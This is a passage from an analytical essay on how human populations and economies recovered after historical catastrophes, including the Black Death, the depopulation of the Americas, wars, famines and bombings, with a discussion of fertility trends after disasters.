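The estimate of β is −0.87 for growth up to 1400 and −0.28 for growth up to 1500, where −1 would mean that the cities that lost more people had not caught up at all and 0 that they had caught up completely. A city that lost 50% of its people instead of 40% was therefore about 9 percentage points further below its old size in 1400, but only about 3 points further below in 1500. By 1600, the death rate no longer had a detectable effect.

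This comparison would be misleading if the plague had mostly struck cities that were already declining. But neither a city's size nor its access to trade predicted how many people died there. Venice lost 60% of its people and Milan only 15%. Jedwab and colleagues also used three sources of variation that had little to do with a city's prospects:

- **Date of arrival.** The plague became less deadly as it spread. Cities it reached three years after landing at Messina, in Sicily, had death rates 39 points lower than cities it reached within a month.
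- **Distance from Messina.** The ships that brought the plague could have landed elsewhere. Cities near Messina suffered more, even compared with cities that were equally close to the rest of Europe's towns.
- **Season.** The fleas that carried the disease were most active in summer, so cities where the outbreak peaked then tended to lose more people.

These methods give short-run estimates of −1.07, −1.20 and −0.93, close to the original −0.87. The long-run estimates are 0.05, −0.68 and −0.23, none of which differs significantly from zero. But they are imprecise, and the second is consistent with a large permanent loss.

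Even a β of exactly zero would show only that the worst-hit cities had caught up with the others, since β would also be zero if every city had stayed 20% below its old size. The evidence that cities as a group regained their old size comes from the population totals.

Some cities never recovered from the plague. People went back to places with good farmland, a coast or river, or old trade links such as a junction of Roman roads. Towns in the Hanseatic League, a northern European trading network, recovered faster than similar towns outside it. Hamburg and Liège grew quickly, while Winchester and Narbonne became unimportant. The plague left intact the land, harbours and roads that drew people back, but a more destructive catastrophe might not.

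### Migration and the regrowth of the whole population

The review *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) reports that Barcelona lost 36% of its people and regained them within five years. That requires growth of about 9% a year, far more than births could provide. Medieval cities usually had more deaths than births, so they needed newcomers even in good times. After the plague, they competed for immigrants. The Italian town of Orvieto offered them automatic citizenship and ten years without taxes.

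Refilling the cities took few migrants because only about 8% of people had lived in them. Suppose a region has 8 people in cities and 92 in the countryside, and the plague kills 40% of both groups. About 5 people remain in the cities and 55 in the countryside. If 3 of those 55 move to the cities, the cities are full again, but the region still has only 60 of its original 100 people.

Urban records can make a disaster look much milder than it was, because migrants can quickly replace the dead. Roosen and Curtis (2018) argue in *The ‘light touch’ of the Black Death in the Southern Netherlands* that this hid heavy losses across the Low Countries. In their view, historians long thought the plague had touched the region only lightly because they relied on a few urban sources.

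More than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500, and counties with fewer plague deaths had more deserted villages. Villagers seem to have moved to places where the plague had made workers scarcer and wages higher.

The growth rate of 0.26% a year is therefore a poor measure of how fast births replaced the dead. Europe as a whole recovered over 250 years, which implies average growth of 0.20% a year. That average includes a century in which the population of many regions kept falling because the plague returned repeatedly. If Europe's population in 1450 was still 40% below its pre-plague level, and returned to that level by 1600, it grew by 0.34% a year in between. A lower population in 1450 would imply faster growth.

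It is harder to know whether Europe had also returned to trend by 1600, because that depends on how fast its population would have grown without the plague. If its farmland was already full in 1347, the population would have grown little, so returning to its 1347 level also meant returning to trend. If the population would have grown by 0.1% a year, it would have been 28% larger by 1600, and the actual population was still 22% below trend.

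### Where survivors became richer

The Black Death made workers scarce, but English workers at first became poorer. Real wages (what a worker's pay can buy) fell by about 20% in two years as trade broke down and prices soared. A 1349 law also limited pay. Real wages regained their earlier level only in the 1380s, then kept rising until the mid-fifteenth century. According to *Mortality Risk and Survival in the Aftermath of the Medieval Black Death*, they reached levels not seen again until the nineteenth century.

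Jedwab and colleagues are more cautious in their review. The wage records mostly cover large building sites and farms, and they do not show how many days people worked. The number of English holidays that did not fall on a Sunday rose from 20–27 a year before the plague to 38–43 a century later. Output per person also rose less than wages, perhaps because smaller markets left less room for specialised trades. Ordinary people became better off, but probably by less than the wage figures suggest.

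In northern Italy, the gains disappeared as the population regrew, just as the Malthusian model predicts, and incomes kept declining until the nineteenth century. English wages also fell at first, but began a lasting rise in the seventeenth century.

One explanation for this difference is that landowners in north-western Europe switched from grain to livestock, which gave women more paid work. Women then married later and had fewer children, so the population grew more slowly and incomes stayed higher. But late marriage was also common in parts of central Europe that stagnated, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Growing trade probably mattered too. Disease in the cities and frequent wars may also have kept incomes up by killing enough people to slow population growth.

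In some places, survivors did not become richer. Spain already had plenty of land and few workers, so losing people disrupted farming and trade without relieving any shortage of land, and output per person fell. Egyptian farms depended on irrigation works that took many people to maintain. With too few workers, the works fell into disrepair, fields flooded and wages in Cairo declined for about a century. In eastern Europe, landlords imposed or tightened serfdom after 1500, which stopped many peasants from using the labour shortage to demand better terms.

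Land per survivor alone was therefore a poor guide to living standards. Survivors also had to work the land with fewer people and keep what they grew.

### Population downturns over 30,000 years

The Black Death is a single case, and most older societies left no population records. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) uses radiocarbon dates instead. Plants and animals absorb radioactive carbon while they live, and it decays at a known rate after they die, so archaeologists can estimate the age of charcoal, bones or seeds from an ancient settlement. If larger populations leave more of this material behind, the number of dates from each period roughly shows how the population changed.

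Riris and colleagues collected dates from 16 regions, covering 30,000 years, and added up the probable ages in each region to make a curve. They then fitted a model of steady exponential growth and simulated the curves it would produce. They counted a downturn wherever the real curve fell below the simulated range, and found 154.

For each downturn, they measured how far the population fell and how much of the loss it regained. If b is the level at the start, x the lowest point and e the level at the end, then

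resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (b + |b − x|)

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

If a population falls from 100 to 60 and ends the downturn at 90, its resistance is 0.43 and its resilience is 0.6. A resilience of 1 means the population regained everything it lost, and 0 means it regained nothing.

The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 lasted more than 500. These lengths are not recovery times, because a downturn ended when the curve returned to the range the growth model predicted. In 86% of cases the curve was then still below its starting level, though in about 40% it had regained at least nine-tenths of that level. Another downturn often began before the population had fully recovered. Recoveries within a generation or two seem to have been unusual.

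Riris and colleagues found that populations with more frequent downturns lost less (resistance) and recovered better (resilience). Frequency explained about 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% in resilience. Farming and herding societies had more frequent downturns than foragers. Riris and colleagues suggest that survivors learned to cope with their environment and passed this knowledge on.

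The study's measure of frequency is flawed, however, because it divides the number of downturns a region had experienced so far by the length of the current one. A region's third downturn therefore gets a frequency of 60 per thousand years if it lasts 50 years, but only 10 if it lasts 300. Shorter downturns get higher frequencies, and they also give the population less time to fall. This could produce part of the link between frequency and resistance even if people learned nothing from earlier downturns. The data also suffer from survivorship bias, since a population that died out in its first downturn could never have a second. The finding is therefore weak evidence that past disasters make societies better at recovering.

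Radiocarbon counts also have more general limits. *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* notes that they assume the amount of carbon people leave behind is proportional to their number and that the dated samples are random. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, since people may change how they live and archaeologists choose where to dig. A dip in the counts can also appear without a real fall in population. For Easter Island, *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* found that sampling error and the conversion of radiocarbon ages into calendar years could explain every wiggle in the curve.

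We can see from the counts that large declines were common and often lasted for generations, but not how many people died, whether some moved away, or how many children the survivors had.

### Slow and failed recoveries

The Americas after 1492 are the clearest example of a failed recovery. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined 119 regional estimates and concluded that about 60.5 million people lived there when Columbus arrived. A century later, the population had fallen by about 90%, to around 6 million. The middle half of their results ranges from 45 to 78 million for the initial population and from 87% to 92% for the decline. These ranges show how much published estimates disagree, and Koch and colleagues did not judge which estimates were better. Two often-quoted earlier totals for the whole hemisphere are about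 40 million and 112 million.

Diseases new to the Americas caused most of the deaths. But Livi‐Bacci (2006), in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, points out that people who saw the collapse also blamed forced labour, war and the disruption of everyday life. These causes also made recovery harder.

A priest's survey of the Yucay Valley in Peru shows how a recovery could begin and then fail. In 1569, he counted the men, women and children in more than 800 households. Covey, Childs and Kippen (2011), in *440-year-old document sheds new light on native population decline*, found surprisingly many children under 10 and calculated that women were having more than enough daughters to replace themselves, so the population would have grown if conditions had stayed the same.

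But there were few children aged 10 to 14, probably because hunger and disease had struck around the time they were born. When this small group reached its main childbearing years in the 1580s, new epidemics arrived. Few children were born, and many of them died. Another epidemic came around 1614, as the children of the 1580s were starting families. Spanish officials rarely reduced their demands for taxes and labour as the number of workers fell. The valley lost about 40% of its people between the 1570s and 1600.

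Recovery also varied across the Americas. Newson (1993) reports that many native groups in the Caribbean were nearly extinct by the mid-sixteenth century. The native population of Mexico and Central America began to recover slowly in the seventeenth century, while that of the Andes declined throughout the colonial period. According to *Peruvian population census of 1725-1740*, an epidemic shortly before that census, two centuries after the Spanish conquest, killed perhaps a quarter of Peru's native people.

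Regrowth from 6 million to 60 million would take about 900 years at the 0.26% a year calculated for European cities. The Americas probably had 60 million inhabitants again by around 1850, but many of them were European settlers, enslaved Africans or their descendants. The total overstates the recovery, because the societies that suffered the catastrophe never regained most of their land or power.

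The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) caused a smaller loss. Estimates for the Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of central Europe, range from about 15% to 40% of the population. Far more people died of plague and hunger than in battle, because armies spread disease and took food. The population probably returned to its pre-war level between 1710 and 1750. Later wars slowed regrowth, especially along the Rhine, but migrants from Switzerland and elsewhere helped resettle empty villages.

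The Taiping war (1850–1864), a rebellion against China's Qing dynasty, killed 20 to 30 million people by the usual estimates, or 5% to 7% of the country's population. The highest estimates exceed 70 million. Other rebellions and a severe famine in the late 1870s delayed recovery, and China probably didn't regain its pre-war population until around 1910. The worst-hit provinces took much longer, even though migrants from other provinces settled on abandoned farmland. By official counts, Zhejiang, Anhui and Jiangxi all had fewer people in 1953 than in 1850.

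| Case | Share of population lost | Time to return to level | What slowed or helped regrowth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European cities after the Black Death | About 40% on average, from 5% to 80% in most cities | Up to 200 years on average, but 5 in Barcelona and never in some towns | Migrants from the countryside |
| Europe after the Black Death | 30–60% | About 250 years | Plague kept returning |
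| Native peoples of the Americas after 1492 | 87–92% within about a century | Never for many Caribbean groups, and centuries elsewhere | Epidemics, forced labour and conquest |
| All inhabitants of the Americas | As above | About 350 years after 1492 | Settlers and enslaved Africans |
| Holy Roman Empire after the Thirty Years' War | 15–40% | 60–100 years after the war | Later wars, but also migrants |
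| China after the Taiping war | 5–17% | About 45 years after the war, and over 85 in some provinces | Other rebellions and famine, but also migrants |

*Population losses and recoveries before industrialisation. The ranges reflect disagreement between estimates and are not all statistical margins of error.*

### What the recoveries had in common

In every case where the population regrew, the survivors or newcomers had land to spare. Women in these societies usually had many children, so nobody had to persuade people to have larger families. But many of those children died young, and even in good times births only slightly exceeded deaths. Regrowth therefore depended heavily on how often another disaster struck.

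A population growing by 0.5% a year, faster than Europe's grew after 1450, gains about 10.5% in 20 years. If an epidemic then kills 10% of people, the population ends up slightly smaller than it started, and if this happens every 20 years, it never recovers. This helps explain why Europe's population kept falling for a century after the Black Death despite high wages, and why the high birth rate in the Yucay Valley was not enough for its population to recover.

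Even with a recovery as slow as Europe's, a catastrophe would remove little of the value of a very long future. If Europe's population stayed 40% below its old level for a century and then closed the gap in a straight line over 150 years, the total shortfall was equivalent to 175 years at the lowest point. For a worldwide catastrophe with the same recovery, the long-term value ratio would be 0.000175 if humanity had a million years ahead of it, assuming the old level was also the trend. The Black Death therefore supports the case for prioritizing extinction risks, at least for societies in which land limits the population and survivors have large families.

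But the Black Death killed only 5% to 14% of the world's people, according to an estimate cited in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, so it was not a worldwide collapse. Most of the other recoveries drew on migrants from places that had suffered less. If a catastrophe struck every region equally hard, no such places would exist. Survivors might still refill the best cities and farmland, but the world's population would grow only if births exceeded deaths.

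## How populations respond where people choose family size

The populations that regrew before industrialisation already had large families, but today small families are normal for most people. The United Nations estimates that fertility averaged 2.25 births per woman worldwide in 2024, as Ip (2025) reports in *The Depopulation Bomb*, and two-thirds of people live in countries where it is below two. After a catastrophe, those countries' populations would regrow only if survivors had more children than people there have now.

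Births often rise after a disaster, but usually for temporary reasons. Parents may have another child after losing one, and couples may have the children they put off while life was dangerous. These births add little to a population that has also lost many of its adults. For the population to recover, people would have to want larger families for generations.

### Births after mass death

The most careful study comes from the Indonesian province of Aceh, where the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed roughly 5% of the people, according to The Conversation's *A huge fertility boom followed the Boxing Day tsunami*. Losses varied widely between neighbouring communities because the shape of the coast protected some and exposed others. In *The Effects of Mortality on Fertility*, Nobles, Frankenberg and Thomas (2014) compared communities where the tsunami killed 29% of people on average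 with nearby ones where almost nobody died. They used a survey that began ten months before the tsunami and followed women for five years after it.

Fertility in the communities with many deaths rose from 2.18 births per woman in 2000–2004 to 2.67 in 2006–2009. In the others it fell from 2.74 to 2.52. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the effect of the deaths was

(2.67 − 2.18) − (2.52 − 2.74) = 0.71 births per woman

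The standard error is 0.21, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 0.3 and 1.1.

Mothers who had lost a child were about 10 percentage points more likely to give birth again than similar mothers in the same community. This was also true of mothers whose children had been too old to breastfeed, so the return of ovulation after breastfeeding stopped doesn't fully explain the difference. But replacing lost children explained only about 13% of the overall rise. Women who had no children before the tsunami also contributed by starting families sooner where more people had died.

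Women who start having children sooner don't necessarily have more of them, and five years was too short to find out how many these women eventually had. Four years of higher fertility did little to refill the communities. An extra 0.71 births over 35 childbearing years is about 0.02 births per woman per year. Of every 100 people in the worst-hit communities, 71 survived. If a quarter of the survivors were women of childbearing age, those women had about 1.4 extra children in four years, which replaced 5% of the 29 dead. But if fertility had stayed at 2.67, these communities could have regained their old size in about 40 years without any migrants.

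Cambodia had a longer rebound. About a quarter of its people died under the Khmer Rouge between 1975 and 1978, and fertility fell by a third. Heuveline and Poch, in *The impact of violence on fertility*, found that a two-year burst of marriages followed, and that married couples then spent about a decade having children at a higher rate than before the regime. That seems too long for couples to have merely been catching up. But Cambodians had large families before the Khmer Rouge, and raising children was still fairly cheap afterwards, according to *The impact of armed conflict on adolescent transitions*. Fertility has roughly halved since the early 1990s, so Cambodians today might respond very differently.

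After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the effect on births depended on whom a woman had lost. The genocide killed at least 500,000 people, about a tenth of the population, in 100 days. *The Effects of Conflict on Fertility* (Kraehnert, Brück and colleagues, 2019) used three national surveys to follow births for up to 15 years. Women who lost a child in the genocide had 10% more births afterwards than similar women who did not. This difference appeared in the first five years and later reversed, so it was probably due partly to women having children sooner. Women who lost a brother or sister had 5% fewer births. Women also had fewer children where the killing had left a shortage of men.

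Births usually fall during a war and rise when it ends, as *Learning From Natural Experiments to Accelerate Demographic Research on Climate-Related Threats* notes. In France, fertility fell to about 1.2 births per woman in 1916, jumped to about 2.7 in 1920, and returned to near its pre-war level within a few years. Postponed births explain that pattern well.

The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, nearly 14% of its population. In Russia, births per woman fell from over four in 1940 to under three in 1950. The Soviet population still regained its pre-war size by about 1956, because even the lower birth rate was well above replacement. A country that starts with 1.5 births per woman is already below replacement.

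The baby boom after the Second World War lasted much longer than the one after the First. American fertility rose from about 2.2 births per woman in the late 1930s to 3.7 in the late 1950s. War deaths cannot have been the main cause, since the war killed only about 0.3% of Americans, and neutral Sweden and Switzerland had baby booms too. But the boom shows that people who can choose small families sometimes choose larger ones.

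Epidemics seem to lower births, at least at first. *Human fertility after a disaster* (Lee, Batyra and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of disasters other than wars and counted 77 falls in births and 26 rises. The rises mostly followed physical disasters such as storms and earthquakes. After the first months of COVID-19, births fell in Italy, Colombia and parts of the United States, while a study of 22 rich countries found mixed results.

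This tally is weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts large and small effects equally and many of the studies cover only the first year. Among the results that adjusted for existing fertility trends, 59% were falls, which could easily be due to chance. COVID also killed well under 1% of humanity, so it is a poor guide to how people would behave after losing half of everyone they knew. Lee and colleagues found little sign that births were more likely to rise in high-fertility countries, though few of the studies covered such countries.

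### Does scarce labour make families smaller?

HIV in Africa looks like a good test of the Barro-Becker prediction that mass death can lower fertility by raising wages, because the virus killed many working-age adults and left farms and factories intact.

Young (2004), in *The Gift of the Dying*, argued that the epidemic was lowering fertility in South Africa in two ways. People avoided unprotected sex, and scarce labour made women's time more valuable. He expected later generations to be richer as a result, since fewer people would share the country's capital. If p is the share of people infected, his estimate implies

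births = births without HIV × e^(−1.63p)

At an infection rate of 20%, births would be 28% lower.

Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan (2010), in *HIV and Fertility Revisited*, traced this result to missing data. Young reconstructed births from 1961 to 1998 using a single survey, but South Africa had no HIV figures before 1990. He assumed a rate of zero for the earlier years, which made up 66% of his observations. When they used only the years with real data, the estimate changed from −1.63 to +1.64, which would mean 39% more births at the same infection rate. When they started the sample in 1986, the effect was zero. They drew no general conclusion, which seems right because the estimate changes sign with the starting year.

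Later surveys tested people for HIV, so researchers no longer had to rely on antenatal clinic figures. Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan cite two studies, one of 13 African countries and one of 12, which found that uninfected women had about as many children where HIV was common as where it was rare. But in a follow-up on sub-Saharan Africa, *In sorrow to bring forth children*, Young again found that fertility fell. Women there also said they wanted fewer children and used more contraception, so he attributed the fall to choice rather than infertility.

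Even if Young is right that fertility fell, wages may not have caused the fall. Fear of infection would also make people use contraception, and because HIV kills slowly, families had to spend years caring for the sick. The evidence from HIV therefore gives little support to the Barro-Becker prediction that a population could keep shrinking after a catastrophe because labour was scarce. It doesn't refute the prediction either, since no country lost a third of its people to HIV at once.

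### Two populations still below their old size

| Population | Before | Low point | Latest estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Island of Ireland | 8.2 million (1841) | 4.2 million (1926, and again in 1961) | 7.4 million (2024–2025) |
| Jews worldwide | 16.6 million (1939) | About 11 million (1945) | 15.8 million (end of 2023) |

The latest Irish figure combines official estimates of 5.46 million people in the Republic and 1.93 million in Northern Ireland. The 1939 and 2023 figures for the Jewish population come from Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics.

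The Great Famine killed about a million people in Ireland between 1845 and 1852, and at least another million left. The population kept falling for decades because emigration exceeded natural growth. More than 4 million people emigrated between 1851 and 1921, but the population fell by only about 2.3 million, so births must have exceeded deaths by around 2 million. Many women never married, but those who did had large families. As late as the early 1960s, with the population near its lowest point, women in the Republic had about four children each.

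Ireland is weak evidence that survivors of a worldwide catastrophe would fail to replace the dead, because those survivors could not emigrate. The descendants of the people who lived in Ireland in 1841, including those abroad, now far outnumber that original population. Irish fertility has fallen to about 1.5 births per woman, and much of Ireland's recent population growth comes from immigration.

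The Holocaust killed about 6 million Jews, more than a third of the world's Jewish population. Since 1948 that population has grown by about 0.4% a year, while the world's population has more than tripled. The number of Jews is now close to its 1939 level but probably far below trend. The demographer Sergio DellaPergola has estimated that without the Holocaust there might be 26 to 32 million Jews today.

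Migration doesn't explain the slow growth of the world's Jewish population, because it cannot lower a worldwide total. It does explain much of the fall in the number of Jews outside Israel, from almost 11 million in 1948 to about 8.6 million. Those communities would be larger if they had had more children and if more children of mixed marriages had grown up Jewish. Assimilation shrinks a community but not the human population, so only the low fertility is relevant to a global catastrophe. In Israel, by contrast, Jewish women have about three children each, although the country is rich and contraception is easy to get, so prosperity alone does not rule out regrowth.

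### Will fertility stay below replacement?

In the chapter *Depopulation and Longtermism* (2025), the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue that no future is more likely than one in which people worldwide have too few children to replace themselves. In an earlier draft, *With a Whimper* (2023), they calculated how quickly births would fall from about 140 million a year in 2022 if the whole world settled at a fertility rate already common in some part of it.

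| Births per woman | Where fertility was near this level | Births fall below 20 million a year | Births fall below 10 million a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | South America | 2495 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 2345 | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 2275 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 2240 | 2280 |

The world last had only 10 million births a year around 800 BCE. Geruso and Spears worry that a few centuries of population decline would leave humanity small enough for a lesser disaster to cause its extinction, though they do not expect the decline itself to continue that far.

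Geruso and Spears's main evidence is that no country has yet reversed such a decline. Among women born since 1950 in countries with good records, the average number of children a woman had over her lifetime fell below 1.9 in 27 countries, and it has not risen above two again in any of them. Government efforts to encourage parenthood have not restored replacement fertility. Geruso and Spears also cite a forecast that gives a 90% chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300.

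Looking only at women born since 1950 leaves out an earlier reversal. In England and Wales, women born around 1907 had about 1.8 children on average, while those born in the mid-1930s had about 2.4. That recovery did not last, but it is an exception to the claim that low fertility never rebounds. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, similarly objects that Geruso and Spears dismiss the possibility that later generations will want more children. Seventy years of data cannot rule out such a change over several centuries.

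At 1.66 births per woman, each generation is about 79% as large as the last, so the population halves roughly every 85 years. A catastrophe that killed half of humanity would therefore reduce the population to a size it would otherwise have reached about 85 years later.

A catastrophe's long-run effect on population depends on what eventually stops the decline from low fertility. If people have more children once the population is small enough, perhaps because homes and land become cheap, a catastrophe would make them do so sooner, and the population would return to trend. If the decline instead ends at a particular date, because of a new religion or a technology that makes raising children easier, the population would stay at half its trend. The evidence so far supports Geruso and Spears, who see no force that pushes fertility back towards two children per woman as a population shrinks.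 They point out that Japan's fertility has been below replacement for 50 years.

### Could families with many children restore growth?

Alexandrie and Eden cite a 2019 paper by Jason Collins and Lionel Page, who expect evolution to reverse the decline as people who inherit a tendency to have large families, through genes or culture, become a larger share of the population.

For a group that few outsiders join, the condition for growth is roughly

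f × h > 2.1

where f is the number of births per woman and h is the share of children who keep the group's way of life. The Amish, a traditional Christian community in North America, have about six children per woman and keep around 85% of them, which gives 5.1. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years. At that rate they would match today's world population in under 300 years.

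Few groups come close to this. If women in a group average 2.5 children and 80% of those children stay, 2.0 per woman remain, and the group shrinks. This is Arenberg and colleagues' main objection in *Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*. Geruso and Spears divided Indian women into 16 groups by education, religion and region, and found that fertility was falling in every group and the gap between groups was narrowing. They also doubt that the social pressure that holds a small community together would work on hundreds of millions of people.

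Differences between families have so far raised average fertility by only about 4% in populations with fewer than three births per woman, according to research that Geruso and Spears cite. An increase of that size would lift a rate of 1.66 births per woman to 1.73. A simulation they cite suggests that even a group with consistently very high fertility would need around seven centuries to make a major difference to world population.

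Geruso and Spears therefore have the stronger argument for the next few centuries, but not for the next 10,000 years, where Collins and Page are more convincing. Over hundreds of generations, a single group would be enough to restore population growth if its children stayed in the group and continued to have large families. A catastrophe that killed half of such a group would set it back by one doubling, or about 20 years for the Amish. The population would still eventually reach the same limit set by land or other resources. So low fertility could easily delay recovery for centuries, but it is much weaker evidence that the population would never return to trend.

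The social determinants model fits modern societies best of the three fertility models. The Malthusian model cannot explain why fertility is so low in rich countries, and nobody has clearly observed the further decline that the Barro-Becker model predicts after large losses. But the social determinants model needs two corrections, because survivors sometimes have more children for a few years, as they did in Aceh, and norms about family size can change within a generation.

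### Would a return to farming bring back large families?

There are several reasons to expect more births if a catastrophe destroyed modern industry. People would run out of contraceptives. Many would have to farm, and children would be useful in the fields. Children would also support their parents in old age, and few women would have a salary to lose by having them.

Farming does not guarantee large families. Geruso and Spears note that French fertility has been falling since the 1700s, when most people still worked on the land and nobody had modern contraception. Couples limited births largely through withdrawal and abstinence. Survivors of a catastrophe who wanted small families could do the same. Sudden poverty does not by itself bring back large families either. In Russia, fertility fell from about 1.9 births per woman in 1990 to 1.2 in 1999 as the economy collapsed.

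Survivors would also need more births just to keep their numbers steady. If 40% of girls died before they could have children, replacement fertility would rise from about 2.05 to

2.05 / 0.6 = 3.4 births per woman

French women had about that many children in the mid-nineteenth century, and the population barely grew. Clean water and basic hygiene would save many children and lower the number of births needed, so the medical knowledge survivors kept could matter as much as the number of children they wanted.

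If a catastrophe reduced a society to farming, birth rates would probably rise within a few generations, as people who had grown up with small families died and their grandchildren adapted to life on the land. But the population could still grow slowly. At 0.2% a year, roughly the rate in late nineteenth-century France, a population that had lost 90% of its people would take about 1,150 years to return to its former size.

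## How economies recover from war, disaster and mass death

Survivors could regain their old living standards long before the population recovers, because output per person depends on the tools, skills, technology and institutions available to each person. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year and a war cuts its output by 20%. It might then grow faster than 2% until it catches up with its pre-war trend. It might go back to growing at 2%, which would return it to its pre-war level in 11 years but leave it permanently 20% below trend. Or the war might also lower its growth rate, so that it falls further below trend every year.

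| Path after losing 20% of output | 10 years later | 35 years | 100 years | 200 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returns to trend, closing 2% of the gap each year | 17% | 10% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Grows at the old rate from a lower level | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Grows at 1.5% a year instead of 2% | 24% | 33% | 51% | 71% |

*Output lost relative to trend.*

After ten years the three paths differ by only a few percentage points, so they are hard to tell apart in practice. Few studies follow economies for much longer than 20 years.

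### Why growth theory predicts catch-up

The standard theory comes from the economist Robert Solow. In his model, as in the Barro-Becker model, output is Y = A K^(1/3) N^(2/3), where K is capital, N is the number of workers, and A represents technology and knowledge. If a war destroys half the capital but leaves the workers and their knowledge intact, output falls by 21%. Each remaining machine produces 59% more because there are more workers per machine. Investment therefore earns a higher return than before the war.

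Suppose 5% of capital wears out each year and the economy normally grows by 2%, so that investment equals 7% of the capital stock. If people keep saving the same share of their income, investment after the war equals 11% of the remaining stock. Capital then grows by 6% a year at first, and its growth slows towards 2% as the economy approaches its old path.

With these numbers, the economy closes about 4.7% of the remaining gap each year and half of it in 15 years. Comparisons of countries and regions usually suggest a slower rate of about 2% a year, which gives a half-life of

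ln 2 / 0.02 = 35 years

One explanation for the slower rate is that skills are also a kind of capital and take a generation to build. If a war destroys buildings but leaves a skilled workforce alive, recovery should take less than 35 years.

The prediction of catch-up growth applies to lost capital. A shock that reduces all factors of production in the same proportion leaves capital per worker unchanged, so survivors have no unusually profitable investments to make. Catch-up could also fail in a poverty trap, where people become so poor that they consume everything they produce and cannot save to rebuild. In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) tested whether wars create such traps.

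### Bombed cities and defeated countries

American bombers destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities during the Second World War, along with two-thirds of the cities' productive capacity. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) studied the populations of 303 cities, most of which escaped serious damage. It compared each city's growth after the war with the change bombing had caused between 1940 and 1947. A coefficient of −1 would mean that bombed cities regained their old share of the population, and 0 would mean that they regained none of the share they had lost.

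The estimate for 1960 was −1.05, or −0.76 after adjusting for each city's pre-war growth rate. By 1965 the adjusted estimate had reached −1.03, so bombed cities were back on their pre-war trend within 20 years. Reconstruction grants explained little of this recovery, accounting for less than one percentage point of growth in Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which grew by 55% to 96% from 1947 to 1960.

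Most of the missing residents had fled rather than died. In cities with any casualties, bombing killed an average of only 1% of the population, so much of the recovery was people returning home. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are better tests of recovery from mass death, because the atomic bombs immediately killed at least 21% and 8.5% of their residents. Both cities still returned to their earlier growth trends. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* found that people and businesses within Hiroshima had returned to their pre-war pattern in five years, even though the bomb had flattened the centre and spared the outskirts. In a follow-up on 114 cities, Davis and Weinstein found that a city typically regained even the industries it had lost.

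German cities recovered less completely. Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm (2003), in *The Strategic Bombing of German Cities during World War II*, used the same method and found a coefficient of −0.52 for West German cities in 1963. At that rate, a city whose share of the population fell by 30% during the war would still have been about 16% below its prewar share, ignoring the general movement of people to cities. A shortage of housing was an important constraint on recovery. Vonyó (2012), in *The bombing of Germany*, found that urban factories stood partly idle after the war because cities could not house enough workers.

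In East Germany the coefficient was zero, so bombed cities had regained none of their lost share by 1964. The government built new industrial towns instead of restoring old centres. It completed only 0.5 million homes between 1950 and 1961, while West Germany, with about three times as many people, built 3.1 million. The new border also cut railways and roads that had linked the region with the west. The estimate is uncertain because the sample includes only 21 East German cities, but it suggests that recovery depends on more than how much survived the bombing.

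Vietnam was much poorer than Japan or Germany, and the United States dropped at least three times as many tons of bombs on Indochina as it had dropped in the Second World War. About 70% of the bombs that fell on Vietnam hit a tenth of its districts. Bombing was heaviest near the 17th parallel, where foreign diplomats had drawn the border between North and South in 1954. Miguel and Roland used distance from that line to separate the effect of bombing from whatever else made a district rich or poor.

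"The Long-Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam" found no lasting local harm from US bombing across 584 districts. An average amount of bombing raised the poverty rate in 1999 by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, on a base of 41%, but the data fit anything from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s but then grew faster. The state had invested more in them, which may have kept them out of a poverty trap.

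By contrast, *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) finds that the bombing has held back economic growth in neighbouring Laos. Unexploded bombs still make farmland dangerous there, so the damage continues in some places.

Whole countries have also rebounded. *The Costs of Major Wars* (Organski and Kugler, 1977) examined 32 cases of winners, losers and neutrals. The losers were much weaker at first, but the effects of defeat disappeared within 15 to 20 years, a recovery the paper calls the phoenix factor.

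### Losses that lasted

Studies that compare many countries usually find only partial recovery. *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) found that output partly rebounds after civil wars but not significantly after financial crises. In charts that the economist Chris Blattman discusses, output is still depressed a decade after a currency crisis, and the loss is about three times as large when there is also a banking crisis. The weak recovery from financial crises does not necessarily contradict Solow's theory, because a banking crisis destroys no machines and so creates no shortage of capital for investors to fill.

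Civil wars may do more damage than Cerra and Saxena thought. Mueller (2012) corrected their coding of the wars and found an average loss of 18% of output. *Apocalypse Laos* cites a World Bank estimate of a 15% loss immediately after a typical civil war.

*Macroeconomics of War and Recovery* (Balima, Ladreit and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest recent data, covering 170 outbreaks of conflict between 1946 and 2024. It compares countries at war only with countries that had been at peace for years, so that other wars do not distort the comparison. Output fell by about 3% when fighting began, 7% within five years and 11% within ten. These averages include many small conflicts. Losses were about twice as large in conflicts that killed more than 100 people per million inhabitants.

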